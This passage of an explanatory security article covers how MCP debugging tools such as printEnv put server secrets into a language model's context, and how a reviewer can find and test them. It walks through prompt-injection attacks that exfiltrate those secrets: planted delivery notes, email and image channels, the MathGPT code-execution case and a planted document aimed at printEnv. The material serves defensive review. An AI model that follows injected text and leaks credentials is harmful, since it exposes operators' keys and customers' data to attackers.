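# Server configuration and environment variables exposed to language models through debugging tools

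## Why a server's secrets can reach a language model

Many applications let a language model use external software. A developer writes a function, such as one that looks up an order, and a server offers it to the model as a tool. When the model's output requests the tool, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the returned text, called the tool result, to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. To do this work, the server needs secrets, such as a database password or an API key, that give access to whoever holds them. These secrets can reach the model when a tool returns the server's settings. For example, a diagnostic tool meant to help someone find out why a server is not working may print the password along with the port number, which puts the password in the model's context. Anyone who can influence the model's next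 output may then be able to extract it.

The examples here come mostly from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools and data to applications built on language models. The same mechanism exists in any framework that feeds tool results back to a model. A public directory listed 714 MCP servers in January 2025 and 16,098 that July, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*.

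### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named text value that a program receives when it starts. Whatever launches the program (a shell, a hosting platform, a chat application) supplies the variables, the operating system copies them into the new process, and code in that process can look up any of them by name.

Developers keep secrets in environment variables for practical reasons. The source code contains only the variable's name, so access to the repository does not by itself reveal the production password. The same code can use a test database on a laptop and the real one in production without edits. Nearly every programming language and hosting platform supports environment variables.

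Environment variables aren't protected from code running inside the process. The operating system doesn't set permissions on individual variables, so a function that needs only the database password can also read the payment key, and so can every third-party library the program loads. Nothing marks a value as secret either, since the operating system treats both a password and a time zone as strings. Code can read all the variables as easily as one. *Env*, a documentation page for the Java platform Dirigible, describes one call that returns a single variable and another that returns the full environment as JSON, a common text format, and recommends the second as "handy for debug endpoints".

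### An example: the order desk

In an invented example, a small shop has a chat assistant that both its customers and its staff use. An order-desk server with 14 environment variables runs behind the assistant. Four of the variables are secrets, and the other ten are harmless: the port, the log level, the time zone, the currency, the release number, the hosting region, the request timeout, the sender address for emails, the address of the warehouse system and the name of the deployment.

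| Secret | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Database connection string | Read or change customer and order records, as far as the database account allows |
| Payment key | Call the payment company's service as the shop |
| Email-service token | Send email in the shop's name |
| Session-signing key | Forge the signed values by which the website recognises a logged-in user |

The server has tools for looking up an order, sending an email, and showing the server's configuration. A developer wrote the configuration tool when emails were going out from the wrong sender address and she wanted the assistant to tell her which settings the server had loaded. She needed only one value, but the tool returns all 14 because returning all of them took one line of code.

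### Where MCP servers get their credentials

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that some servers get their credentials from the environment. An application can reach an MCP server over HTTP or STDIO. With STDIO, the application starts the server as a child process on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, sets out a login flow for HTTP based on OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens. STDIO servers should not follow that flow and should "instead retrieve credentials from the environment". In specifications of this kind, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The revision's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists nine major changes, including the removal of sessions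 and the opening handshake, but it lists no change to this rule.

In practice, the rule that a local server should get its credentials from "the environment" means getting them from environment variables. For example, a Model Context Protocol configuration for connecting a local GitHub server to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has an `env` block with a slot for the user's GitHub access token. The rule covers only where the server gets its credentials, so a tool that returns all of them to the model does not break it.

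Servers that run over HTTP have a similar problem. OAuth controls who may call them, but the specification forbids them to accept or pass on tokens meant for other services. A server that calls a payment company therefore needs a separate credential, often a long-lived key, which its operator has to store somewhere. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many MCP tools require API keys because not every service that people want to connect to a model supports OAuth, and these keys typically arrive through command-line arguments or environment variables.

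There is one large attempt to count how common this is. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, reports research by Astrix, a company that sells credential security for AI agents. Its team collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README, the introductory file that tells people how to install and run the software. The results:

- about 88% of servers require credentials;
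- about 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, which are long-lived and which people rarely replace;
- about 8.5% use OAuth;
- 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables.

These figures are less reliable than they look. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real MCP server, which would leave roughly 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the article's title. Skverer warns that the model probably misjudged the yes-or-no question behind the 88%. That figure is the sum of the 53%, the 8.5% and a further 26.4% of servers that mentioned credentials of a type the model could not identify. Without that last group, it falls to about 62%. The article also describes the 79% as a share of API keys in one place and of servers in another. Even if the 79% were twenty points too high, though, environment variables would still be the usual route for an API key.

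Along with the study, Astrix released a tool that fetches a secret from a vault and starts the MCP server with the secret in its environment variables. This keeps the secret out of the configuration file, where malware could read it or a careless backup could expose it. A debugging tool that prints the environment can still reveal the secret, because the running server still holds it.

### One tool call from start to finish

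The path from a handler, the server function that does a tool's work, to the model's context is short. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the current sequence of messages from listing the tools to calling one, and the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), shows the same sequence through to returning the result.

1. The client, the part of the application that speaks MCP, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The application puts these into the model's context.
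2. A user writes a message. The model's output names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments.
4. The server runs the matching handler. The handler is ordinary code in the server's process, so it can read whatever the process can read, including all the environment variables.
5. The handler returns a result, most simply a piece of text, and the server sends it to the client.
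6. The client passes the result to the model, which produces its next output with that text in its context.

Nobody has to name the tool in the second step. The specification classes tools as "model-controlled", which, according to the software company Zuplo's glossary, means that the model can discover and invoke a tool on its own, based on its context and the user's prompts. A staff member at the shop who writes that emails look wrong today may well trigger a call to the configuration tool without knowing that the shop has one.

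MCP specifies the format of a tool's result but leaves the content to the server. A database password can be returned in the same text field as a weather report, and no step checks for secrets unless someone adds a filter. MCP is designed so that the model sees the result. When the 2026 revision removed sessions, the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advised developers who need to carry information between calls to have one tool return an identifier and let the model pass it to the next, because the model can see it.

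Chat applications usually send the conversation so far with each new request, so a password printed in the second exchange is normally sent to the model again in the twentieth. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the password too, and if the application saves transcripts, the password is also stored in them.

### The printEnv tool

The shop's configuration tool is invented, but MCP's maintainers publish a server with a real counterpart. The server, called "everything", exercises the protocol's features so that people who build clients have something to test against. Its 2025 code, which the MCP directory Glama reproduces in *everything.ts*, includes a tool called `printEnv`. The tool takes no arguments, and its description reads "Prints all environment variables, helpful for debugging MCP server configuration". It returns a single text item containing the result of `JSON.stringify(process.env,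 null, 2)`, which is the running program's whole environment as indented JSON.

Because the tool takes no arguments, a caller cannot request just the log level. The handler has no list of permitted names, does not mask values, and does not check who is calling or why. On the order-desk server, it would return 14 entries, including the payment key along with ordinary settings such as the currency and the port.

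The tool does limited harm in its original setting. According to *everything*, an entry in another company's registry (Stacklok's), the server lets people test a client without external APIs or credentials, so it should have no keys of its own to print. Its output depends on the application that started it. A child process ordinarily inherits its parent's entire environment unless the parent restricts it, and a developer's shell often contains cloud credentials unrelated to MCP.

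The maintainers' warnings are written for people deciding what to install. The README in the Model Context Protocol repository presents its servers as reference implementations and educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". The package page, Model Context Protocol's *Everything MCP Server*, adds that this one "is not intended to be a useful server". The model gets the tool's description, where the only guidance is that the tool is helpful for debugging.

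The code quoted above is from 2025, and the server has changed since. A later README, which Metorial's *Everything MCP Server* reproduces, keeps the sentence about a test server but moves the list of tools to a separate document. Anyone running a 2026 release can check whether it still returns the whole environment by looking at the installed package's list of tools and reading the handler. Other servers also offer close copies of the example, such as *printEnv*, which Glama lists for a demonstration server.

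### Who can set off the call

To get the order desk's secrets, an attacker needs the model to request the configuration tool and the result to end up somewhere the attacker can read it. Prompt injection can achieve both. In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model writes the hostile instructions. For example, a customer might use a pretext to try to get the assistant to display the server's settings. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in content that the model reads. For example, a customer might place an order and write a command to the assistant in the delivery-note field. When a staff member later asks about that order, the lookup tool returns the note with the rest of the record, which puts the attacker's instructions in the model's context even though the attacker isn't part of that conversation.

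Which of the two attacks matters depends on who owns the secrets. The shop's assistant is open to both. But when someone runs an MCP server on a laptop with their own GitHub token, a direct attack would mean stealing from themselves, so the danger lies in the web pages, issues and documents that the model reads for them.

Both attacks matter mainly because a model can't reliably tell instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never treats a value as part of the command. A language model has no such separation, because the application joins its own instructions, the user's message and every tool result into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from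 all of it. Markers in the sequence show which part came from whom, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text found in a document. But the model processes the markers as input too, and training can make an unwanted output less likely without ruling it out, so an attacker who can try many wordings may find one that works.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, draws the same comparison in its Top 10 for MCP. Its entry on prompt injection describes the model as the interpreter and text as the payload, and attributes the attack's strength to developers designing models to follow natural-language instructions. The exposure of server settings belongs mainly under another entry, MCP01, "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure". That entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets in model memory or protocol logs, and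 lists prompt injection, compromised context and debug traces as ways for attackers to retrieve them. A configuration tool on a server like the order desk combines prompt injection with debug traces. The list is a classification by practitioners and is still in beta. It supports treating this exposure as a recognised category of risk, but it doesn't measure how often such thefts happen.

### How this differs from a debug page on a website

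Web developers have long used debug pages that print a server's environment. These pages are convenient but can expose secrets, and the people who write them know this. The pkg.go.dev documentation for a small program that returns its environment variables over the web includes the question of whether to run it in production, with the answer "Absolutely not!"

The usual defences for a page like that are to remove it from production, require an administrator's login or make it reachable only from the internal network. The last two restrict who can send the request. On a website that is enough, because whoever sends the request also reads the response.

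With a tool, the caller is a program that outsiders can steer with text. The order-desk server receives the request from the shop's own chat application, over the proper connection and with valid credentials if it requires any, so every identity check passes. The attacker has not touched the server, but reached the application through a delivery note, which the application reads. If the server runs over STDIO, there may not even be a network port to attack. The client starts the server as a local subprocess, and the two may run with equivalent privilege, as the Model Context Protocol's security policy points out. Security engineers call a program like this chat application a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who has none.

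The attacker has one more obstacle than with an open debug page. The response goes into the model's context, so the attacker still needs an outbound channel, meaning any route by which text from the context can reach them. For a customer in the chat, the assistant's reply is enough. Whoever wrote the delivery note is not in the conversation and can't see the reply, but could use the order desk's email tool to receive the text. A reviewer who looked at the three tools separately might approve the lookup and email tools, and also the configuration tool because only the shop's own application can call it. This review could miss the theft because it requires all three tools and can't be seen in any single handler.

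## Finding the tools and outputs that return configuration

To search for this exposure, the reviewer lists every tool the server offers, reads the handler behind each one, traces each secret from where the code reads it to where text leaves the server, and then runs the server with fake secrets and looks for them in the output. The first two steps take little effort and reveal the obvious cases, such as the order desk's configuration tool. The other two reveal secrets that pass through several functions before leaving the server or that appear only while it is running.

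### Listing every tool

The best list of tools is the one the running server returns in response to a `tools/list` request. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used a small custom client to connect to 100 MCP servers and collect the name, description and input schema of 1,856 tools, about 19 per server.

Searching the source code for tools is less reliable because developers register them in many ways. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 200 servers by hand. Of the 100 written in Python, 54 declared each tool with a marker above its function, but 32 mixed styles or followed no standard pattern. Of the 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript, 44 sent every call through one handler that picks the function by name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a program that extracts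 tools from source code but misses any that a server adds in a loop.

A server can also decide at start-up which tools to offer. It may include debugging tools only when a certain variable is set, so the reviewer should request the tool list under the production settings. MCP servers can also offer resources, which are pieces of data that the application can load without a tool call. A settings file offered as a resource needs the same check.

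Names and descriptions help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they aren't enough to rule out a tool. Glama's *get_environment* describes a tool as returning the operating system, Node.js version, memory use and hostname without exposing secrets. Glama's *get environment* describes a tool on another server that retrieves environment variables.

### Reading each handler

Some handlers return the whole environment, which appears in JavaScript code as `process.env` with no variable name after it and in Python as `os.environ`. The `printEnv` tool is the clearest example. Other handlers mask the values, but not always well. Glama's *get_environment_variables* shows a demonstration server's handler that prints every variable's name beside the first five characters of its value. In a long API key, those characters may be only the provider's standard prefix, but they could be most of a short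 password. An attacker can also learn which services the server uses from the names alone.

A tool that looks up one variable at a time can still expose every secret in a few calls if it accepts any name, because the model supplies the name. Glama's *env get*, a typical lookup tool, returns the value for a given key, and the same server also has tools for listing and searching the variables. Glama also lists a lookup on another server that returns all the variables when the call gives no name. Glama's *Get environment* describes a tool that reads either the process's variables or a `.env` file, a text file from which many programs load their settings. Its arguments for selecting keys and masking secrets are both optional, and the model fills them in, so an attacker who can steer the model may be able to leave the masking off.

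Status tools return an object that holds the server's settings, often alongside facts such as whether a service is responding. PolicyLayer's *debug_env_vars* describes a tool on a price-data server that returns "Environment variable and token information". A reviewer would have to read the handler to learn whether this includes the token itself or only its expiry date. PolicyLayer, which sells a service for controlling tool calls, rates the tool as low risk because it only reads data. That rating is reasonable for the risk of a tool changing something, but a read-only tool can still leak a password. A status tool can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. If its handler returns the whole settings object and a developer later adds a payment key to that object, the next status call returns the key.

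Error messages can contain secrets that the handler never returns on purpose. For example, the error that Python's `requests` library raises for a rejected web request includes the full URL, along with any API key the server put in it. If the handler doesn't catch the error, an MCP framework will typically turn it into an error result, which the client passes to the model. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists unhandled exceptions as one way secrets reach a model, although none of its three case studies is about an error. Stack traces, which list the function calls in progress when something failed, are worth checking separately because some debugging modes also print the variables' values.

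Debug logging writes values to a terminal or a file for a developer to read. One server that Yan and colleagues examined puts an access token in the headers of a web request and then writes all the headers to its debug log. Logged text can reach a model if the surrounding framework captures what a program prints. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent skill called google-workspace. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a language model application can load and run. This one prints the user's access and refresh tokens, and the framework adds them to the model's context. MCP servers can also send log messages to the client through the protocol, as the "everything" test server did every 15 seconds, according to the README from Model Context Protocol. The reviewer then has to find out what the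 client does with these messages.

Tools that inspect containers, processes or hosting settings can expose other programs' secrets as well as the server's own. A container is an isolated environment for running a program. Its definition often includes the program's environment variables, so a tool that returns the full definition also returns any password it contains. A list of running processes usually shows the command that started each one, including any key in its arguments. Chen and colleagues found 77 skills that pass credentials in insecure ways, such as in command-line arguments or web addresses.

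Hou and colleagues cite a vulnerability in mcp-server-kubernetes, a server for managing containers. The server returned the logs of running programs to the model, and text in those logs could influence a later tool call. The vulnerability was indirect prompt injection rather than a leaked secret, but a tool that reads logs will also return a password if a program has logged one.

### Shell and file-reading tools

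A server can expose its settings without a configuration tool. When a shell tool runs a command, the command normally inherits the server's environment variables. The standard `printenv` command prints the value of every variable if the caller names none, according to the manual page hosted by DESY, a German physics laboratory. A server with an unrestricted shell tool therefore offers the equivalent of a `printEnv` tool, even when its tool list doesn't mention the environment.

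File-reading tools expose the same values in stored form. They may be able to return a `.env` file or the chat application's configuration file, whose `env` blocks can hold keys for several servers. Linux also presents each process's starting environment as a file, which other programs running under the same account can normally read. A tool with access to that file can return the environment without running a command.

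Reviewers should treat an unrestricted shell or file tool as a full environment dump. Removing the order desk's configuration tool would achieve little if the same server still had a tool that could read any file by its path.

### Copies of printEnv

Developers often start from example code, and `printEnv` has spread beyond the reference server that MCP's maintainers wrote for testing. The clearest copy is in the MCP Elicitations Demo Server. Glama reproduces its handler, which returns the whole environment using the same expression as the original. The server's code lists 14 tools, and at least eight match tools in the reference server's README, including those that add two numbers and return a tiny test image. The developer evidently copied a set of examples and added to it.

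The evidence for other servers is weaker. Glama's entries for Genkit MCP and a server called EpicMe both include a `printEnv` tool with the original description word for word. A third server, listed as "everything-server", has a reworded description with the same meaning. These entries show that the description spread, but not that the servers use the same handler.

The same description, except for its first word, also appears under another name. Glama's *Print Environment Tool* describes `get-env` on a server called MCP Action Firewall, and begins with "Returns" instead of "Prints". A firewall of this kind may be passing on the tools of a server behind it, in which case the reviewer would need to read that server's code.

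A search for the name `printEnv` would miss this last case, so it helps to also search tool descriptions for phrases such as "all environment variables". If a developer copies the tool from a test server to a production server, it can print real secrets.

### Tracing secrets with taint analysis

Reading handlers one at a time works when the secret and the output are close together. In larger servers, one file may load a password, another may put it in a settings object and a third may return the object. Taint analysis is a method for following such a value through the code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, define it with three sets:

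- sources, the places where the data of interest enters the program;
- sinks, the places where that data would do harm;
- sanitizers, the operations that make the data safe.

A program has a flaw if data can get from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. To find leaked settings, the reviewer treats reads of secrets as sources, and tool results, errors and logs as sinks.

Suppose the order desk had this handler for checking its connection to the payment company:

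```js
async function paymentStatus() {
  const key = process.env.PAYMENT_KEY;
  const settings = { region: "eu", auth: key };
  console.error("Payment settings:", settings);
  return {
    content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(settings) }]
  };
}
```

The source is `process.env.PAYMENT_KEY`, so the analysis marks `key` as tainted. The next line copies `key` into `settings.auth`, which taints the `settings` object. The object then reaches two sinks. `console.error` writes it to the server's error output, and the `return` statement sends it to the client as text for the model. Neither statement contains `PAYMENT_KEY`, so a text search for that name would find only the first line of the function.

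The developer could fix both leaks by changing `auth: key` to `auth: key ? "set" : "missing"`. The handler would still report whether the key exists, but `settings` would contain no part of its value. An automatic analyser needs a rule that recognises the new expression as a sanitizer, or it may keep reporting a leak. Li and colleagues used an analyser that treats any function with a redaction-like name as a sanitizer, so it could miss a real leak if a function called `redact` failed to remove the secret.

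Many security analysers trace the input a tool receives rather than the data it returns. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), for instance, treats a tool's parameters as the sources because it searches for hostile input that reaches dangerous operations, such as running a command. A server that returns its database password can therefore pass this kind of scan.

Hou and colleagues tested five analysers on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL, a widely used general analyser, found one, Semgrep found eight, Snyk Code found ten, and the MCP-specific MCPScan found eleven. Their own program found 30. These scores don't predict how well any of the tools would find a leaked setting, because the program was designed for vulnerabilities like those in the test, and most of the 32 involve hostile input rather than leaked secrets. But they partly attribute CodeQL's poor result to a limitation that also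 matters for leaked settings. Its default rules don't treat a tool's return value as a point where data leaves the server.

Even the best-scoring program isn't set up for this search. It treats return values as sinks, but it mainly traces outside content to them, such as web responses, files and command output. To automate the search, a reviewer will probably have to write a rule with the server's own secrets as sources and its tool results as sinks.

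### Running the server with fake secrets

Code shows what a server could return, but the actual output also depends on the server's deployment. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that three large studies of MCP code could not detect deployment-specific settings or behaviour that appears only in a live server. For example, a hosting platform may add variables that do not appear in the code, and a full environment dump would return those too.

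In the last step, the reviewer starts an isolated copy of the server with the production configuration but replaces each secret with a canary value, a fake secret whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. Chen and colleagues tested skills this way. They made fake credentials in the formats of real ones, such as Amazon and OpenAI keys, and supplied them through environment variables, configuration files and the arguments specified in each skill's documentation. Each credential contained a marker unique to the skill, to show which skill had leaked it. On a single server, using a different value for each variable is more useful, because a leak then shows which secret was exposed as well as which tool exposed it.

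The reviewer should call every tool directly with a test client rather than ask a model to do it, since a model might never choose the tool that leaks. One call with normal arguments isn't enough. The order desk's reviewer would also leave out optional arguments, send invalid ones, and switch off the test database to see what the error contains. The places to search for the fake values include:

- tool results and error results;
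- log messages that the server sends to the client;
- the server's terminal output and log files;
- files that the server writes while it runs;
- network requests to anywhere other than the service that needs the secret.

The search should include recognisable fragments and common encodings of each canary value, as well as the complete value. Searching only for complete values would miss the handler that prints five characters of each variable, and a handler that returns a secret in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text.

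A service will reject a fake password, so a test with fake secrets won't produce the access token that the service returns after a successful login. The google-workspace skill prints such tokens. A disposable test account lets the reviewer complete the login without risking a production credential. Testing also misses any code that the calls never reach, so it supplements the tracing.

### How often skills leak credentials

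The two largest studies of how credentials leak through output concern agent skills rather than MCP servers. A skill's scripts typically run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and the framework adds their standard output (the text a program normally prints) to the model's context. A debugging line left in a skill can therefore put credentials in the model's context, as an MCP tool result can.

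Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in isolation with the Claude Code agent, three times under normal use and three times with hostile instructions planted in content that it read. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these skills, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 through malicious design.

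The careless skills contained 1,371 issues, and 1,007 of those issues (73.5%) were in a category the researchers call information exposure. One skill can contain many bad print statements, so the 1,007 issues came from only 352 skills, about 2% of the sample. The researchers attribute the category mainly to debug logging, but it also includes secrets in API responses.

Li and colleagues found far fewer leaks. They screened all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, another public registry, with an analyser that traces credentials to printed output. It flagged 2,511 skills. Of these, 433 had some evidence of a credential, such as a variable named after a key, within a few lines of the print statement. The researchers read the code of all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks. The rest of the 433 printed something harmless, such as a hostname, a file path, the name of a credential or a masked preview.

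The 22 are a minimum. Almost all the other flagged skills had no such evidence near the print statement, but a random sample of 100 of them contained six real leaks. That suggests about 125 more among the 2,075 skills in this group, with a margin of error from roughly 60 to 260. In five of the six, the code read the secret in a different function or file from the print statement, so a search near that statement couldn't find it.

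The researchers then looked for evidence at the point where the code reads the value. This search picked out 652 skills, and about 11% of a sample of 100 were leaks. They used a stricter version of the analyser for this test, so they don't add its result to the 22.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP, February 2026 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Skills covered | Random sample of 17,022 | All 48,682 |
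| What counts | Sensitive values in logs, debug output or API responses | A real secret value printed to the program's output |
| Main evidence | Running the skills, then manual review | Static analysis, then manual review |
| Skills with such leaks | 352 (about 2.1%) | 22 confirmed (0.05%); about 147 with the estimate (0.3%) |

Even with the estimated cases included, the rate on SkillsMP is about seven times the rate on ClawHub. Some of the gap may come from the registries having different authors and different collections of skills. The definitions also differ, since Chen and colleagues include sensitive values such as user IDs, while Li and colleagues count only real secrets.

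The methods probably matter too, because running a skill can reveal secrets that exist only at runtime. For example, the google-workspace skill prints tokens that it gets from a login. The ClawHub analyser would probably miss these tokens because it starts from environment variables and credential files.

Chen and colleagues also counted a skill as vulnerable if it leaked only when they planted hostile instructions, which was true of 237 of their 437 careless skills. The agent, rather than the skill's code, may have caused some of those leaks, since Li and colleagues found in their own test that injected commands mostly ran in the agent's shell. Neither team ran its method on the other's skills, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

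Neither rate applies directly to MCP servers. Over STDIO, a server's standard output carries the protocol's messages. A stray debugging line there is not a valid tool result, and a client should reject or ignore it rather than give it to the model. Over HTTP, printed text usually goes to a terminal or the hosting platform's logs. The model sees it only if something else brings it into the context, such as a tool that reads logs or a shell tool that captures the output of scripts. The outputs that matter most are therefore the results and errors that the server's tools return, which the studies of skills were not designed to measure.

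Yan and colleagues ran a static analyser on 10,655 MCP servers and flagged 1,317 (12.4%) for some kind of privacy risk. But 1,110 servers triggered the rule for credentials in logs, and only 43 triggered the rule for sensitive values that flow into a web request or a tool result. Even the 43 may overstate the problem, because the researchers count servers that send an API key to the service the key is for, which is how such keys are normally used.

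The analyser could also miss serious cases. It looks for names such as `token` and `password`, so it might not recognise a handler that returns `process.env` as a whole. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, which suggests few false alarms under their definition. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but a sample of only flagged servers can't show how many the analyser missed. The share of MCP servers with a tool that returns secrets to the model is unknown.

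## How adversarial prompts extract the settings

A tool that returns secrets to the model does not by itself give them to an attacker. For someone to steal a secret through the model, four conditions have to hold:

1. A tool can read the secret. The order desk's configuration tool can, because it returns all 14 variables.
2. Text that the attacker wrote reaches the context, either as a chat message or inside something that a tool returns, such as a delivery note.
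3. The model makes the call and passes on the result, for example by repeating it in a reply or copying it into the arguments of another tool.
4. An outbound channel carries the result to the attacker.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a well-known shorter list: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He doesn't count the model's behaviour as a condition because he argues that nobody can yet reliably stop a model from following hostile text. This section lists the model's behaviour separately because a model sometimes requests the configuration tool for a good reason, before any attack begins.

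### Removing one condition

An attacker can steal secrets through the model only if all four conditions hold, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. If the configuration tool returned only the sender address, the model would have no payment key to send, even if it followed the attacker's instructions. If the assistant read nothing written by outsiders, it would receive no hostile instructions. If the model never called the tool, the secrets would stay on the server. If nothing the model produced could reach the attacker, the secrets would get no further than the conversation, its stored transcripts and the company that hosts the model.

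Some of the four conditions are easier to remove than others. Code determines what a tool returns, so a developer can read the handler to confirm that it leaves out the payment key. Outside text is harder to keep out. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three places where a server's text enters the context word for word, without validation by the framework: the tool's description, its argument descriptions, and its result. Even if a shop lets its assistant read only the shop's own records, connecting another company's server could let in an attacker's text. The model's behaviour is the least certain of the four, because refusals vary with the model and the wording of the request.

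These conditions apply only to theft through a model. If a server is on the public internet and doesn't check who is calling, an attacker can call the configuration tool directly and read the result. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 public servers tested. Some servers without OAuth may check callers another way, such as with an API key, so the share open to anyone is probably lower.

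### The reply as an outbound channel

In a public chat, the assistant's reply goes to the customer, who may be the attacker. The developer can't block all replies without shutting down the chat, and a filter would have to recognise the secret in whatever form the model wrote it.

An attacker who only plants text for the model to read needs another channel to get the secrets out. Willison's examples include a tool that makes web requests, an image that the application loads, and a link that the user clicks. An image works because its address can contain a secret, which the chat window sends to the image's server when it fetches the image. An assistant with no email or web tool may therefore still leak secrets if its chat window displays images from any address.

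According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed flaws of this kind by closing the outbound channel. This works only when the product doesn't need that channel. Most chat windows can do without images from unknown sites, but a customer service product can't stop replying to customers.

### Secrets that are already in the context

An attack can steal a secret that the model read earlier in the conversation. Suppose a staff member asks the shop's assistant why emails have the wrong sender address. The model requests the configuration tool, which puts all four secrets in the context, and answers correctly. Ten minutes later, in the same conversation, she asks about an order whose delivery note contains hostile instructions. Because the payment key is already in the context, the attacker only needs the model to copy it into an email. Requiring her approval for the configuration tool would not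 have helped, because she had a good reason to approve the call.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) tested data theft by prompt injection on a fictitious banking agent. The injected instructions led agents to disclose personal data they had seen while carrying out a task. Most models withheld passwords even when the attack otherwise succeeded, but some passwords still leaked.

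A model may also leak a secret that it refuses to reveal. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put random numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep them secret. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then made ordinary, unrelated requests and trained decoders to infer the number from each model's responses. They could train the decoders without access to a victim's conversation by querying the same public model with numbers of their own choosing and learning how its responses changed.

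The researchers suggest that the leak comes from avoidance. A model withholding certain digits uses them less often elsewhere, and a decoder can learn that pattern. With four-digit numbers, their best attack recovered the whole number 82% of the time, from Claude Opus 4.6. With eight-digit numbers, the best attack recovered 41% of the individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% for guessing. For two of the eight models, the attack never beat chance on numbers of four or more digits.

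Another experiment used prompt injection to make a realistic personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in ordinary-looking output. The attack recovered the complete number in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct requests never obtained it from either model.

These results don't show that an attacker could recover an API key in the same way. Keys are usually much longer and include letters, and the decoders for ordinary output needed the secret's length in advance. They also relied on an instruction to protect a specific value, which a developer is unlikely to have written for a key that a debugging tool printed unexpectedly. Still, a secret in the context may not be safe even if the model refuses to reveal it.

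Starting a new conversation normally removes the secret from the context. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) explains that information from one session can influence a later one only if it is stored, for example in an agent's memory, a file or a database, and the later session loads it. Staff are therefore safer if they start a new conversation after debugging, unless the application has saved the configuration to a memory feature. OWASP has a separate category, MCP10, for contexts that persist or that several users share, which can expose one person's data to another.

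The attacker also benefits because the hostile delivery note stays in the order database and can enter every conversation in which someone looks up that order.

### MathGPT: theft through code execution

MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 was poor at calculation but better at writing programs that could calculate. According to AVID's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the application had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the user the code and the answer.

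One user entered text that led GPT-3 to write code unrelated to maths. He obtained the host system's environment variables and the application's GPT-3 API key, and carried out a denial-of-service attack, which makes an application unavailable to others.

MathGPT had no diagnostic tool, but its code execution gave the attacker the same access as `printEnv` would have. The attacker wrote the hostile prompt and received the key in the application's reply. The key may never have entered GPT-3's context, because the application could show the program's output without sending it back to the model. If so, the theft would have worked even if GPT-3 always withheld secrets in its context.

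The case was a test by someone who reported his findings. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection*, a copy of another record of the case, names him as Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp and classes the case as an exercise. Willison (2023) quotes an account from February 2023 that appears to be Stumpp's but does not name the application. The account attributes the vulnerability to the direct execution of model output, which lets a malicious user run almost any code. MITRE, a US research non-profit, notes that a malicious user could have run up charges on MathGPT's account.

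After the disclosure, the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the framework it was built with, filtered certain prompts and rotated the API key, which made the stolen key useless. Filtering makes another theft harder, but by itself it leaves the new key where code written by the model can read it.

### A planted document and printEnv

*MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, April 2025) gives the clearest demonstration with a diagnostic tool. Its setup connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application for personal computers, to four MCP servers: Chroma for searching documents, a server for sending Slack messages, a server for handling files, and the "everything" test server with its `printEnv` tool. The "everything" server's `env` block contained an OpenAI key and an access token for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

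The attack had five steps:

1. An attacker put a sentence aimed at the model into a publicly available document about MCP. The document ended up on the user's computer, and the user had Claude add it to the Chroma collection.
2. The user asked Claude to search the collection for information about MCP and to perform any actions it returned.
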